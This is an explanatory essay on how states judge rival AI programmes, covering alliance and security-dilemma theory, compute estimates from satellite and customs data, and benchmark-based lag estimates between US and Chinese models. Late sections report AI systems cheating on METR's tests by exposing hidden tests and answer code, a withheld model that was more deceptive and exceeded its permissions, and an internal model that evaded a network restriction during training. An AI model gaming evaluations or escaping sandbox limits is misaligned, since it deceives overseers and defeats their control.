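# How States Assess Threats from Rival AI Programmes When Capabilities and Intent Are Opaque

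## What a state has to judge about a rival, and why AI is hard to see

Threat assessment is a state's judgement of whether another state could and would harm it, how badly, and how soon. Governments have long assessed armies, fleets and missiles this way, and they now have to assess frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China build most of these models. Each watches the other's programme, and other governments watch both. None of them can directly observe what a rival's models can do, what its leaders intend to do with them, or how soon harm could follow.

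In that definition, "could" refers to capability and "would" to intent, and a threat needs both. French nuclear weapons could destroy London, yet British planners do not prepare for a French attack because they do not believe France would launch one. A hostile government with no army causes its neighbour little worry. The difficult cases lie in between, where an observer sees some capability, guesses at the rest, and has to infer intent from behaviour that fits several motives.

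### Walt's four criteria

Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, argued that states form alliances against the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful one. The standard account had long been that states allied against the strongest state. For Walt, threat depends on a state's aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability, and how aggressive its intentions look to others.

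Aggregate power means the total resources a state can draw on, such as population, industry and money. It is hard to measure, and Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, treats every assessment of the distribution of power as an approximation. One index it cites combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A lead in AI would barely show up in such an index, except perhaps in the energy figures. Proximity matters because a state's ability to project power falls with distance, as the same think tank explains in *Grand strategy: The balance of power*. Offensive capability is what a state could do to others with its resources, so a large army that cannot deploy abroad threatens few neighbours.

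The coalitions against Germany in the two world wars show why Walt thought power alone could not explain whom states oppose. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia together controlled 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. Once Russia had left the war and the United States had joined it, the share held by Germany's opponents reached 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. If states simply opposed the strongest power, several of these countries would have chosen the other side. Walt argues that Germany's aggressive actions made it more dangerous than its stronger opponents, and that the Allies knew it. The figures show that power alone cannot explain the coalitions, but they are weaker evidence that intentions were the reason, since Germany also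 bordered several of its enemies and had an army built for attack. Walt concedes that a "balance of threats" would be difficult to measure, but adds that the balance of power is too.

None of the four criteria concerns time. A state can be powerful, close, well armed and hostile, and still be ten years from doing anything. Lawyers use imminence, the closeness in time of a threatened harm, to decide when a state may use force in self-defence before it has been attacked. Scholars of preventive war instead ask when a government would rather fight now than face a stronger rival later. The two kinds of reasoning can conflict even in one person's thinking. Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, called preventive war "suicide from fear of death", but he also said that no government which regarded war as inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment. The legal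 tests differ and need separate treatment. Timing matters a good deal for an AI programme because a rival's models may become dangerous some time before anyone outside can confirm it.

### Revisionist states, status quo states and the security dilemma

States usually assess a rival's intent by asking whether it is a revisionist or a status quo state. A revisionist state wants to change the distribution of territory, power or rules, and would accept losses to do so. A status quo state seeks mainly to keep what it has. These aims are easy to misread from conduct. In 1799 the French government sought no new conquests, but it attacked because it believed that only an offensive would protect the republic and its satellites. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the case to show that a state can behave like an aggressor in order to be left in peace, and that its motive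 did little to reassure its neighbours. He also points out that a status quo state may not remain one, because its current leaders cannot bind their successors.

The German scholar John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for situations in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Robert Jervis developed the idea to explain why states with modest aims end up frightening each other. He contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without threatening anyone but burglars. States rarely have such harmless defences. Before 1914 Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts and seize colonies. British ministers thought the new German fleet only made sense as a weapon against Britain, while their own fleet could never reach Berlin. They were right about the German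 fleet but overlooked the threat that the Royal Navy posed to German trade and colonies in every quarrel, which the Germans knew well.

The dilemma is not equally severe everywhere, and Jervis made its severity depend on the offence-defence balance and on distinguishability.

The offence-defence balance describes whether technology and geography make attacking easier or harder than defending. Jervis divides it into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Where defence is cheaper, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, the rival's next reaction is smaller again, and the arms race settles down. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. Where striking first is better, each side has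 to fear that the other has reached the same conclusion, and waiting for clear evidence is too risky for either.

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as which one actually does. Bismarck's wars had been short, with limited losses, so the governments of 1914 expected the next war to favour the attacker as well, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis writes that if the combatants had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than for the enemy's territory. Leaders could make a similar mistake about any new technology whose effect on warfare nobody has yet seen at full scale.

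Distinguishability is how far an observer can tell offensive from defensive, or military from civilian, uses of a technology. Fixed fortifications are the clearest case of a defensive weapon, since they can keep an enemy out but cannot occupy his land. Most equipment is harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they are used only when enemy planes come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops. Delegates at the disarmament conferences between the wars spent much of their time trying to sort weapons into offensive and defensive, and agreed on little beyond heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns. Jervis accepts that no simple definition will work and that many cases cannot be judged, but he thinks some weapons are plainly more useful for one purpose than the other. He also thinks that where offensive and defensive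 postures do differ, much of the uncertainty about intentions goes away.

Put together, the two variables yield four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive postures** | The worst case: status quo states arm and act like aggressors, and crises easily become wars. Europe before 1914 came close. | The security dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible policies. Jervis thought most of history looked like this. |
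| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, though aggression is possible. States can wait for the warning that a rival's new weapons would give. | The safest case: status quo states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

Critics, including offensive realists, have called the offence-defence balance too vague to explain much, because both attackers and defenders can use most weapons and leaders in the same period have disagreed about which side had the advantage. Charles Glaser, who defends the theory, replies that it doesn't matter whether both can use a weapon. His test compares how a war would go if both sides had the weapon with how it would go if neither did. That test is sensible for tanks, but applying it to AI requires knowing how AI would affect a war, which is disputed.

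### Can a state know what its rival wants?

Realists, who start from the fact that no world government protects states from one another, disagree about how a state should treat a rival's intentions. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers always have some ability to hurt each other and can never be certain that others will not use it. Because survival comes first, he argues, a prudent government judges a rival by what it could do and tries to gain power where it can. On this view, China's growth is alarming whatever its leaders want. Mearsheimer calculated that if China became as rich per person as Hong Kong, it would have about four times the latent power of the United States. An analyst in Beijing who reasoned the same way would be equally alarmed by American power.

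Walt and the defensive realists think that states can and should estimate each other's intentions, and that they do. Their favourite example is the early Cold War. Walt puts the American share of gross world product in 1950 at about 40% and the Soviet share at 13.5%, and American naval and air power was far superior. Western Europe nevertheless allied with the United States, whereas governments that judged by capability alone might have sided with the Soviet Union. But proximity could explain much of this choice without reference to intentions. Soviet troops were in the middle of Germany, while the Americans had an ocean to cross, and Mearsheimer considers water a major obstacle to armies.

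The case of Nazi Germany suggests that a state can learn a rival's intentions, but that doing so can take years. Walt notes that the sluggish response to Hitler ended once events had cleared up any confusion about his aims. Jervis attributes part of the delay to British and French leaders' beliefs about war. They remembered 1914 as a war that skilful conciliation could have avoided, so they guarded against provoking Germany when the greater danger was failing to deter it. They also expected defence to dominate in the next war, which made a relaxed posture seem safe.

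Much of the disagreement is about how certain a government must be before it can be said to know a rival's intentions. An estimate can be useful even though, as Mearsheimer surely rightly says, no government can be certain of another's intentions. Governments act on uncertain estimates of everything else, including capability. Mearsheimer's stronger argument is that intentions can change. A sound judgement about a country's present leaders may be out of date after a succession, while the weapons or data centres they built remain. How much this should worry a state depends on how much harm a mistake would do. After the Napoleonic wars Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides, and if it had waited that long, it might have been too late to respond. Jervis draws the general lesson that states can trust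 more if they can survive being cheated. A state could therefore give weight to a rival's signs of restraint if it expected to recover from the rival's lead in AI, but could hardly do so if it expected to lose its independence.

### Private information and the reasons to distort it

Judging a rival would be much easier if two governments could simply tell each other how strong they were and what they would fight for. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they cannot. It starts by asking why states fight at all, since war is costly and there should be some settlement that both sides would have preferred beforehand.

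Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1, that A would win a war with probability *p*, and that fighting would inflict losses of *c* on A and *d* on B. War is then worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *d* to B, so B would rather concede any share up to *p* + *d* than fight. Any division that gives A between *p* − *c* and *p* + *d* leaves both better off than war, and such a division exists as long as fighting inflicts some losses. Now suppose the two disagree about who would win, and B puts its own chance of victory at *r*. The most B will concede becomes 1 − *r* + *d*. No division is acceptable to both if *p* + *r* − 1, their combined overconfidence, is greater than *c* + *d*, their combined losses from war.

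In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. If each put its chances at 60%, each would value war at $40. They could still settle, but the range of deals acceptable to both would be $20, down from $40 if they agreed on the odds.

Sensible leaders may disagree this much because national pride misleads them, or because war is so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different answers. Fearon sets both explanations aside as departures from strict rationality and concentrates on private information, meaning what each side knows about its own forces, plans and resolve that the other does not. Private information alone does not explain war, because both sides would gain from sharing what they know and avoiding the fight. But each also wants a good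 bargain, which gives it reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter a challenge. It may hide its strength because disclosure would show an enemy where to strike or spoil a surprise, and it may hide its willingness to fight so as not to look like the aggressor. If a rival would respond to a mere announcement by demanding less, every state would make that announcement, whether or not it was true, so the rival learns nothing from it. In July 1914 Russian officials told Berlin that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little.

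The same thing happened with capability before the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if Japan attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved after a decade of reform, which hardly anyone in Europe did. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about its army, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining its plan.

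Hidden information of this kind makes war possible but not certain. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke replied that Fearon's conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Perfect information would not remove every danger either. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace, but would like best of all to shoot the other in the back. They understand each other completely, but neither can make a believable promise not to shoot, and with no sheriff in town that may be enough to start a gunfight. He sees the same problem between states when striking first brings a large advantage.

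### Why AI is harder to see than missiles

Cold War analysts could judge part of a rival's capability by counting its missiles, but AI has no equivalent measure. Land-based missiles are large, and their silos stay in place. Each extra missile needs its own launcher, and two missiles of the same type do roughly the same damage, so the count gave a rough measure of destructive power. Deception was still possible. The Soviet Union supposedly flew the same aircraft over a parade twice, looping round beyond the horizon, to make its fleet look bigger. Counting also left intent unclear, since a land-based missile can hit cities in retaliation or enemy silos in a first strike.

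The most basic reason AI is hard to see is that it is software. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and notes that satellite images and open sources give a fair idea of a rival's military equipment and data-centre capacity. They reveal far less about which algorithms the data centres run or what the resulting models can do. From above, a data centre that trains a frontier model may look much like one that streams films. Unlike a missile, a trained model is a file of numbers, which its owner can copy to another site and improve without building anything.

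AI is also dual use, so military and civilian programmes are hard to tell apart. A model that finds errors in a company's code may find the same errors in an enemy's network, and a model that plans deliveries can help to plan the movement of supplies to a front. States disputed whether missiles were for offence or defence, but they agreed that missiles were weapons. One reader who replied to Delaney expected that even very advanced AI would look mostly like a benign commercial product to other governments, with its military uses growing slowly and almost invisibly. That might keep rivals calm for longer, but it might equally mean that they notice the military uses late. An American official sees a new data centre in Virginia as a cloud business, while his counterpart in Beijing has to consider that the same machines could serve the Pentagon within days. American officials have to consider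 the same kind of military use for a data centre in Inner Mongolia that Chinese officials see as commercial.

Private firms do most AI development in both China and the United States. An intelligence service used to studying a rival's defence ministry therefore has to learn to follow companies, whose behaviour is hard to interpret. Firms have the same incentives to exaggerate and conceal that Fearon identified in states, but for commercial reasons. They may inflate their results for investors and hide their methods from competitors. A firm's plans are also weak evidence of what its government intends. Officials in each country know from experience how imperfectly they control their own companies, but they may more readily believe that the other side's companies take orders.

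A firm may also have more capable models than the ones it releases. Anyone can query a model on public sale, or run and test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. These tests establish only a minimum for the firm's capabilities, because it may have a better model that no outsider has used. Delaney expects the problem to grow as developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer, but he adds that a state with spies inside the leading project would still have decent knowledge of what the project could do.

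The last difficulty, which even a well-placed spy would face, is that the developers themselves may not know what their model can do. They train a model rather than writing its abilities in line by line, then try to find out what it can do, and people sometimes discover new uses well after release. This differs from 1904, when Japanese commanders knew their own army better than anyone else did, and from Fearon's private information, which was a secret that somebody held. With frontier AI there may be no one who knows everything a model can do, so a state could steal every document in a rival's laboratory and still be as uncertain as the laboratory is. Two sets of analysts may also read the same complicated facts differently. Fearon set this kind of disagreement aside as less than strictly rational, but here it may matter as much as secrecy does.

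Delaney concludes that greater uncertainty about a rival's AI probably raises the risk of war, because it makes it harder for states to agree on their relative strength. He is less sure that openness would always help. A government that saw a rival's programme clearly might discover that it was further behind than it had feared. Even with an accurate picture, the gunslingers' problem would remain if the leading state could not credibly promise how it would use its lead.

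## Estimating how capable a rival's AI is

Analysts estimating a rival's AI capability usually start with its chips and buildings, which are harder to hide than software. They count the chips, work out how much training those chips could support, adjust for how efficiently the rival uses them, and check the result against tests of the rival's released models. They then have to guess, with little evidence, what the rival has not released. Most published estimates concern China and come from American or British organisations, though analysts in Beijing face much the same problem in assessing the United States.

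### Counting chips and data centres

Analysts usually measure compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the calculating speed of a single Nvidia H100, an American AI chip from 2022.

Satellite images allow a first estimate of the compute at a single site. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, has used them to study a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It counted one building as operational because the structure was complete and the fans on its cooling towers left coloured smears in the image, a sign that they were turning. Cooling equipment also indicates roughly how much power the machines inside can draw, since nearly all of that power turns into heat. Analysts can then estimate the compute by dividing that power by the power needs of the chips thought to be inside. Epoch AI's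 *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The estimate of power is firmer than the estimate of computing capacity, because satellite images don't show which chips a site uses. Epoch AI concluded from company disclosures and from what Huawei could obtain that the site uses two Huawei chip models, the Ascend 910B and 910C. By its figures, each H100-equivalent takes about 2.1 kilowatts, but more efficient chips would do more computing with the same cooling towers. Epoch notes that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so an analyst who confuses the two figures will be wrong by a factor of about two. A government could also deceive analysts by running fans over half-empty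 halls to look stronger, or by spreading its chips among ordinary buildings to look weaker.

Customs records can help estimate how much AI compute a whole country has. Epoch AI combined them with domestic production figures and estimated that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Comparing two countries' records can also reveal hidden trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries value and classify the same goods differently, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain that way.

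Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first adds up chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted there from legitimate supply chains, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In the largest case, an American indictment accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch assumed that about 25% of the total comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, and Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end would mean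 that prosecutors or journalists have already reported most of the smuggled chips, and the high end would mean that smuggling had supplied most of China's AI compute.

People with a stake in export controls also disagree about the basic facts. Quartz reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had seen "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for the controls, contradicted him. Nvidia stands to lose sales if the controls tighten, while Kessler's department has an interest in defending them. According to the same report, Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen desert data centres. Such plans are much better evidence that the firms want the chips than that they have them.

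A rival's claims about its output are easier to check when production depends on a scarce part. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China still makes only in small quantities. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. A claim by Huawei to produce far more than this would need some explanation of where the memory came from.

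Chinese firms can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit. Satellite images and customs records won't reveal these rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. That figure is an upper limit on Chinese use of rented chips, and very little can be inferred from it about the actual amount.

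In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at this newsletter on Chinese technology, added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented compute, and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague then estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do and got almost the same number. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the colleague had seen Zakaria's result before publishing his own and, as ChinaTalk concedes, his method involved more guesswork.

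### From chips to a lag in months

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, by the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and by the length of the run. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Assuming a developer used all of Horinger for 90 days and achieved 30% of its theoretical speed, the run would take about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a strong Chinese model released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The site could therefore support a run more than sixty times larger.

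A count of chips sets an upper limit on what a rival could train, and that limit may be far above what it has trained. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving users, and they divide them among many customers and projects. Epoch AI thinks that even worldwide, most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Having enough chips to train a particular model therefore does not show that China has secretly trained one.

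Public statements about training hardware can also mislead. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind several leading open-weight models, said that it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei chips, and news reports went further, saying that Huawei chips had been used for some of the training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" covers several stages, from the expensive first pass through trillions of words to much cheaper refinement, and that Huawei never specified which it meant. A reader in Washington could conclude that Chinese chips can already handle a full training run, though nobody had explicitly claimed this.

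Two developers with the same chips may produce models of different quality because one has better training methods or data. Analysts allow for this with "effective compute", meaning physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. They can use it to express a hardware gap as a time lag.

The following illustration uses invented but plausible figures. Suppose that the leader's hardware for training grows 5-fold a year and its algorithms become 3-fold more efficient, so that its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The rival has one-fifth of the leader's physical compute. If *G* is the leader's effective compute divided by the rival's, then the rival's lag in months is

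12 × ln *G* / ln 15.

| Rival's efficiency compared with the leader's | *G* | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Three times greater | 5/3 | about 2 months |
| Equal | 5 | about 7 months |
| Three times lower | 15 | 12 months |

With the chip count held fixed, the rival could be anywhere from 2 to 12 months behind. Moving from one end of ChinaTalk's 90% range for Chinese compute (1.8 to 4.8 million) to the other changes the estimated lag by only about 4 months. Better satellite pictures would narrow the uncertainty about compute, which is the smaller of the two.

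The growth rate matters less unless it changes a great deal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used for the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Using that rate for hardware instead of 5-fold lengthens the middle case from 7 months to just under 8. But if the leader's effective compute grew only 5-fold a year in total, the same rival with the same chips would be 12 months behind. A short lag can mean that the rival is close, or just that the leader is advancing so quickly that a few months makes a large difference in compute.

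Efficiency is hard to observe, but released models offer some clues. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150, with error ranges that overlap heavily. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later, and at the illustration's rate, six months of better algorithms would explain less than a twofold difference in compute. Its developer, Moonshot, may have been very efficient. But Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 "speculative", and Moonshot may have trained its model on the outputs of stronger ones, known as distillation, which spares a developer some of the work of discovery. The index may also overstate Kimi K2.5's ability.

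### Testing the models a rival releases

Once a rival publishes a model's parameters, foreign governments can test it directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) gave the model and its American competitors nine sets of tasks covering cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It modelled the chance that model *i* succeeds at task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ rises from 0 to 1, passing through one half when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI fitted this formula to all the results at once to get a single ability score for each model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8 months earlier.

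DeepSeek's own results showed the model matching American ones that were only two months old. The discrepancy comes more from the choice of tests than from false reporting. On a 2024 university mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI had built and never published, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train for a public test, and some of its questions end up in training data by accident, but neither can happen with a test the developers have never seen.

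A sceptic in Beijing cannot check an unpublished test, and CAISI works for a government with an interest in an American lead. As precautions, CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check the installation. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, which suggests it was not trying to belittle the model. The 8-month estimate still depends on CAISI's decision to give all five fields equal weight. The lag would shrink with more weight on mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 did very well.

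Epoch used a different method and got a smaller figure. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months, or 8 points on its index. But 8 points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than 8 months apart. The gap looks smaller here in months than in points because a lag in months is measured back to the date when a closed model first did as well as today's best open one. If the best closed models have improved sharply since then, open models are further behind than the lag suggests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an American model only 3.4 months older while the best closed model was already well ahead of both.

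Epoch also compared open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Chinese firms make most of the strongest open-weight models, but they do not release the weights of all their models. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service.

For cyber operations, the best evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also tested whether they could break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models released 4 months earlier, but on the network it got only as far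 as one released almost 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

These tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that got through it might fail against a well-defended company. AISI also did little to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It warns that the narrower gap does not show that open models will match the large jumps two American systems, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

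A joint test soon gave some support to that warning. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model reached step 17 of the network attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target when asked to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, while the strongest models did so about 20 times. The estimate of its overall cyber ability is loose because it rests on that one set of 41 tasks. However, an attacker may need only one success, and Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

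CAISI (2026), in its assessment of GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* add two further measurements.

| Tester and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models, combined index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
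| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

All of these estimates fall between 4 and 8 months, which is fairly close agreement for such different methods. They are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models. They also compare only released models.

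### When testers have full access

Even if a rival gave evaluators access to its AI, some doubt would probably remain. American developers gave outside evaluators access in 2026, and the evaluators still could not settle on a number for how capable the systems were.

METR, an American non-profit, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without its usual restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to questions about the company's internal findings (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted the source code containing the answer.

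METR therefore had to decide how to count the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. Each choice is defensible. A model that breaks the rules of a test has not shown that it can do the task, but an intelligence service might value the skill it used to break them. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and relied on other test results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It was also running short of tasks long enough to measure such a model. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the set take a person 16 hours or more.

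ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general reasoning, ran into a different difficulty in September with GPT-6 Astra. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model into simple games without telling it the rules or the aim. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, which differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what it can remember between moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, using memory features that OpenAI had designed for it. With this second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

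Both numbers are correct. The lower is better for comparing companies, but the higher is closer to what OpenAI can do with its own model, so it is usually the relevant one for a foreign intelligence service. An outsider is also more likely to miss it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mixing the two kinds of score causes the opposite error, which is to overestimate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness, which made one generation of progress look far larger than it was.

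### Models that outsiders never test

Developers finish models before releasing them, and some models never come out. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, and the version on Epoch AI's list dates from 16 April 2025. During those four months, only a few outsiders chosen by OpenAI could test o3. Everyone else, including foreign governments, had to rely on the results that OpenAI and those testers published. At the growth rate in the illustration, effective compute grows by a factor of about two and a half in four months.

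The blind spot can become much larger when a developer withholds a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what it had permission to do. An observer who followed only public releases would still be testing GPT-6 Astra, and might take the lack of an October release to mean that OpenAI had run into technical trouble. In fact, OpenAI had built a successor that was more persistent on difficult tasks, and withheld it because of how it behaved.

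OpenAI had at least one other model that it had not made public. On 20 September, this internal research model got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders know of both models only because OpenAI disclosed them, and a company under a more secretive government might have disclosed neither.

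An unreleased model may add little to its country's capability. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped letting its most powerful models use tools until it had further safeguards, so for a time they may have been of little practical use. A company that calls its own model too risky to release is also advertising the model's strength, and a foreign analyst has to consider that motive. To estimate what a rival has held back, analysts therefore have to draw on indirect evidence such as its usual delay between training and release, its spending on research compute, leaks, and what former employees say.

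### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and, by the company's own account, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published the model's parameters for anyone to download. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a single day (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, thought the week-old Trump administration had been as unprepared as investors. OpenAI had told officials from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025), and many people who followed the subject for the government were surprised.

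*China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says" and adding that someone had suggested to him that China might be lying. Anyone with enough computers could download DeepSeek's R1 model and test how powerful it was. What had alarmed people was DeepSeek's claim to have used about $6 million worth of computing, a tiny fraction of what American companies were spending, and outsiders could not check that as easily.

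It is doubtful that DeepSeek had as little hardware as many commentators assumed when they concluded that compute was a poor guide to capability. They reasoned that if a company with so little hardware could match OpenAI, Washington learned nothing by counting chips and achieved nothing by restricting them. But the $6 million figure covered only one training run. Martin Vechev, a computer scientist quoted in Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*, explained that a developer has to run such training many times and carry out many other experiments, so the true cost would be many times higher.

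American export controls had not left China short of chips at the time, either. For about a year, Nvidia could legally sell China slightly weakened versions of its best products. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst, testified to Congress that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion between October 2022 and October 2023. DeepSeek said that it had used only the legal H800. Allen did not claim to know whether it had also used banned H100s, but he observed that it would have had good reason to hide this, since it would have been admitting to a breach of American law. The doubt matters because DeepSeek's methods must have been extraordinarily efficient if it used few chips, but only good if it used many.

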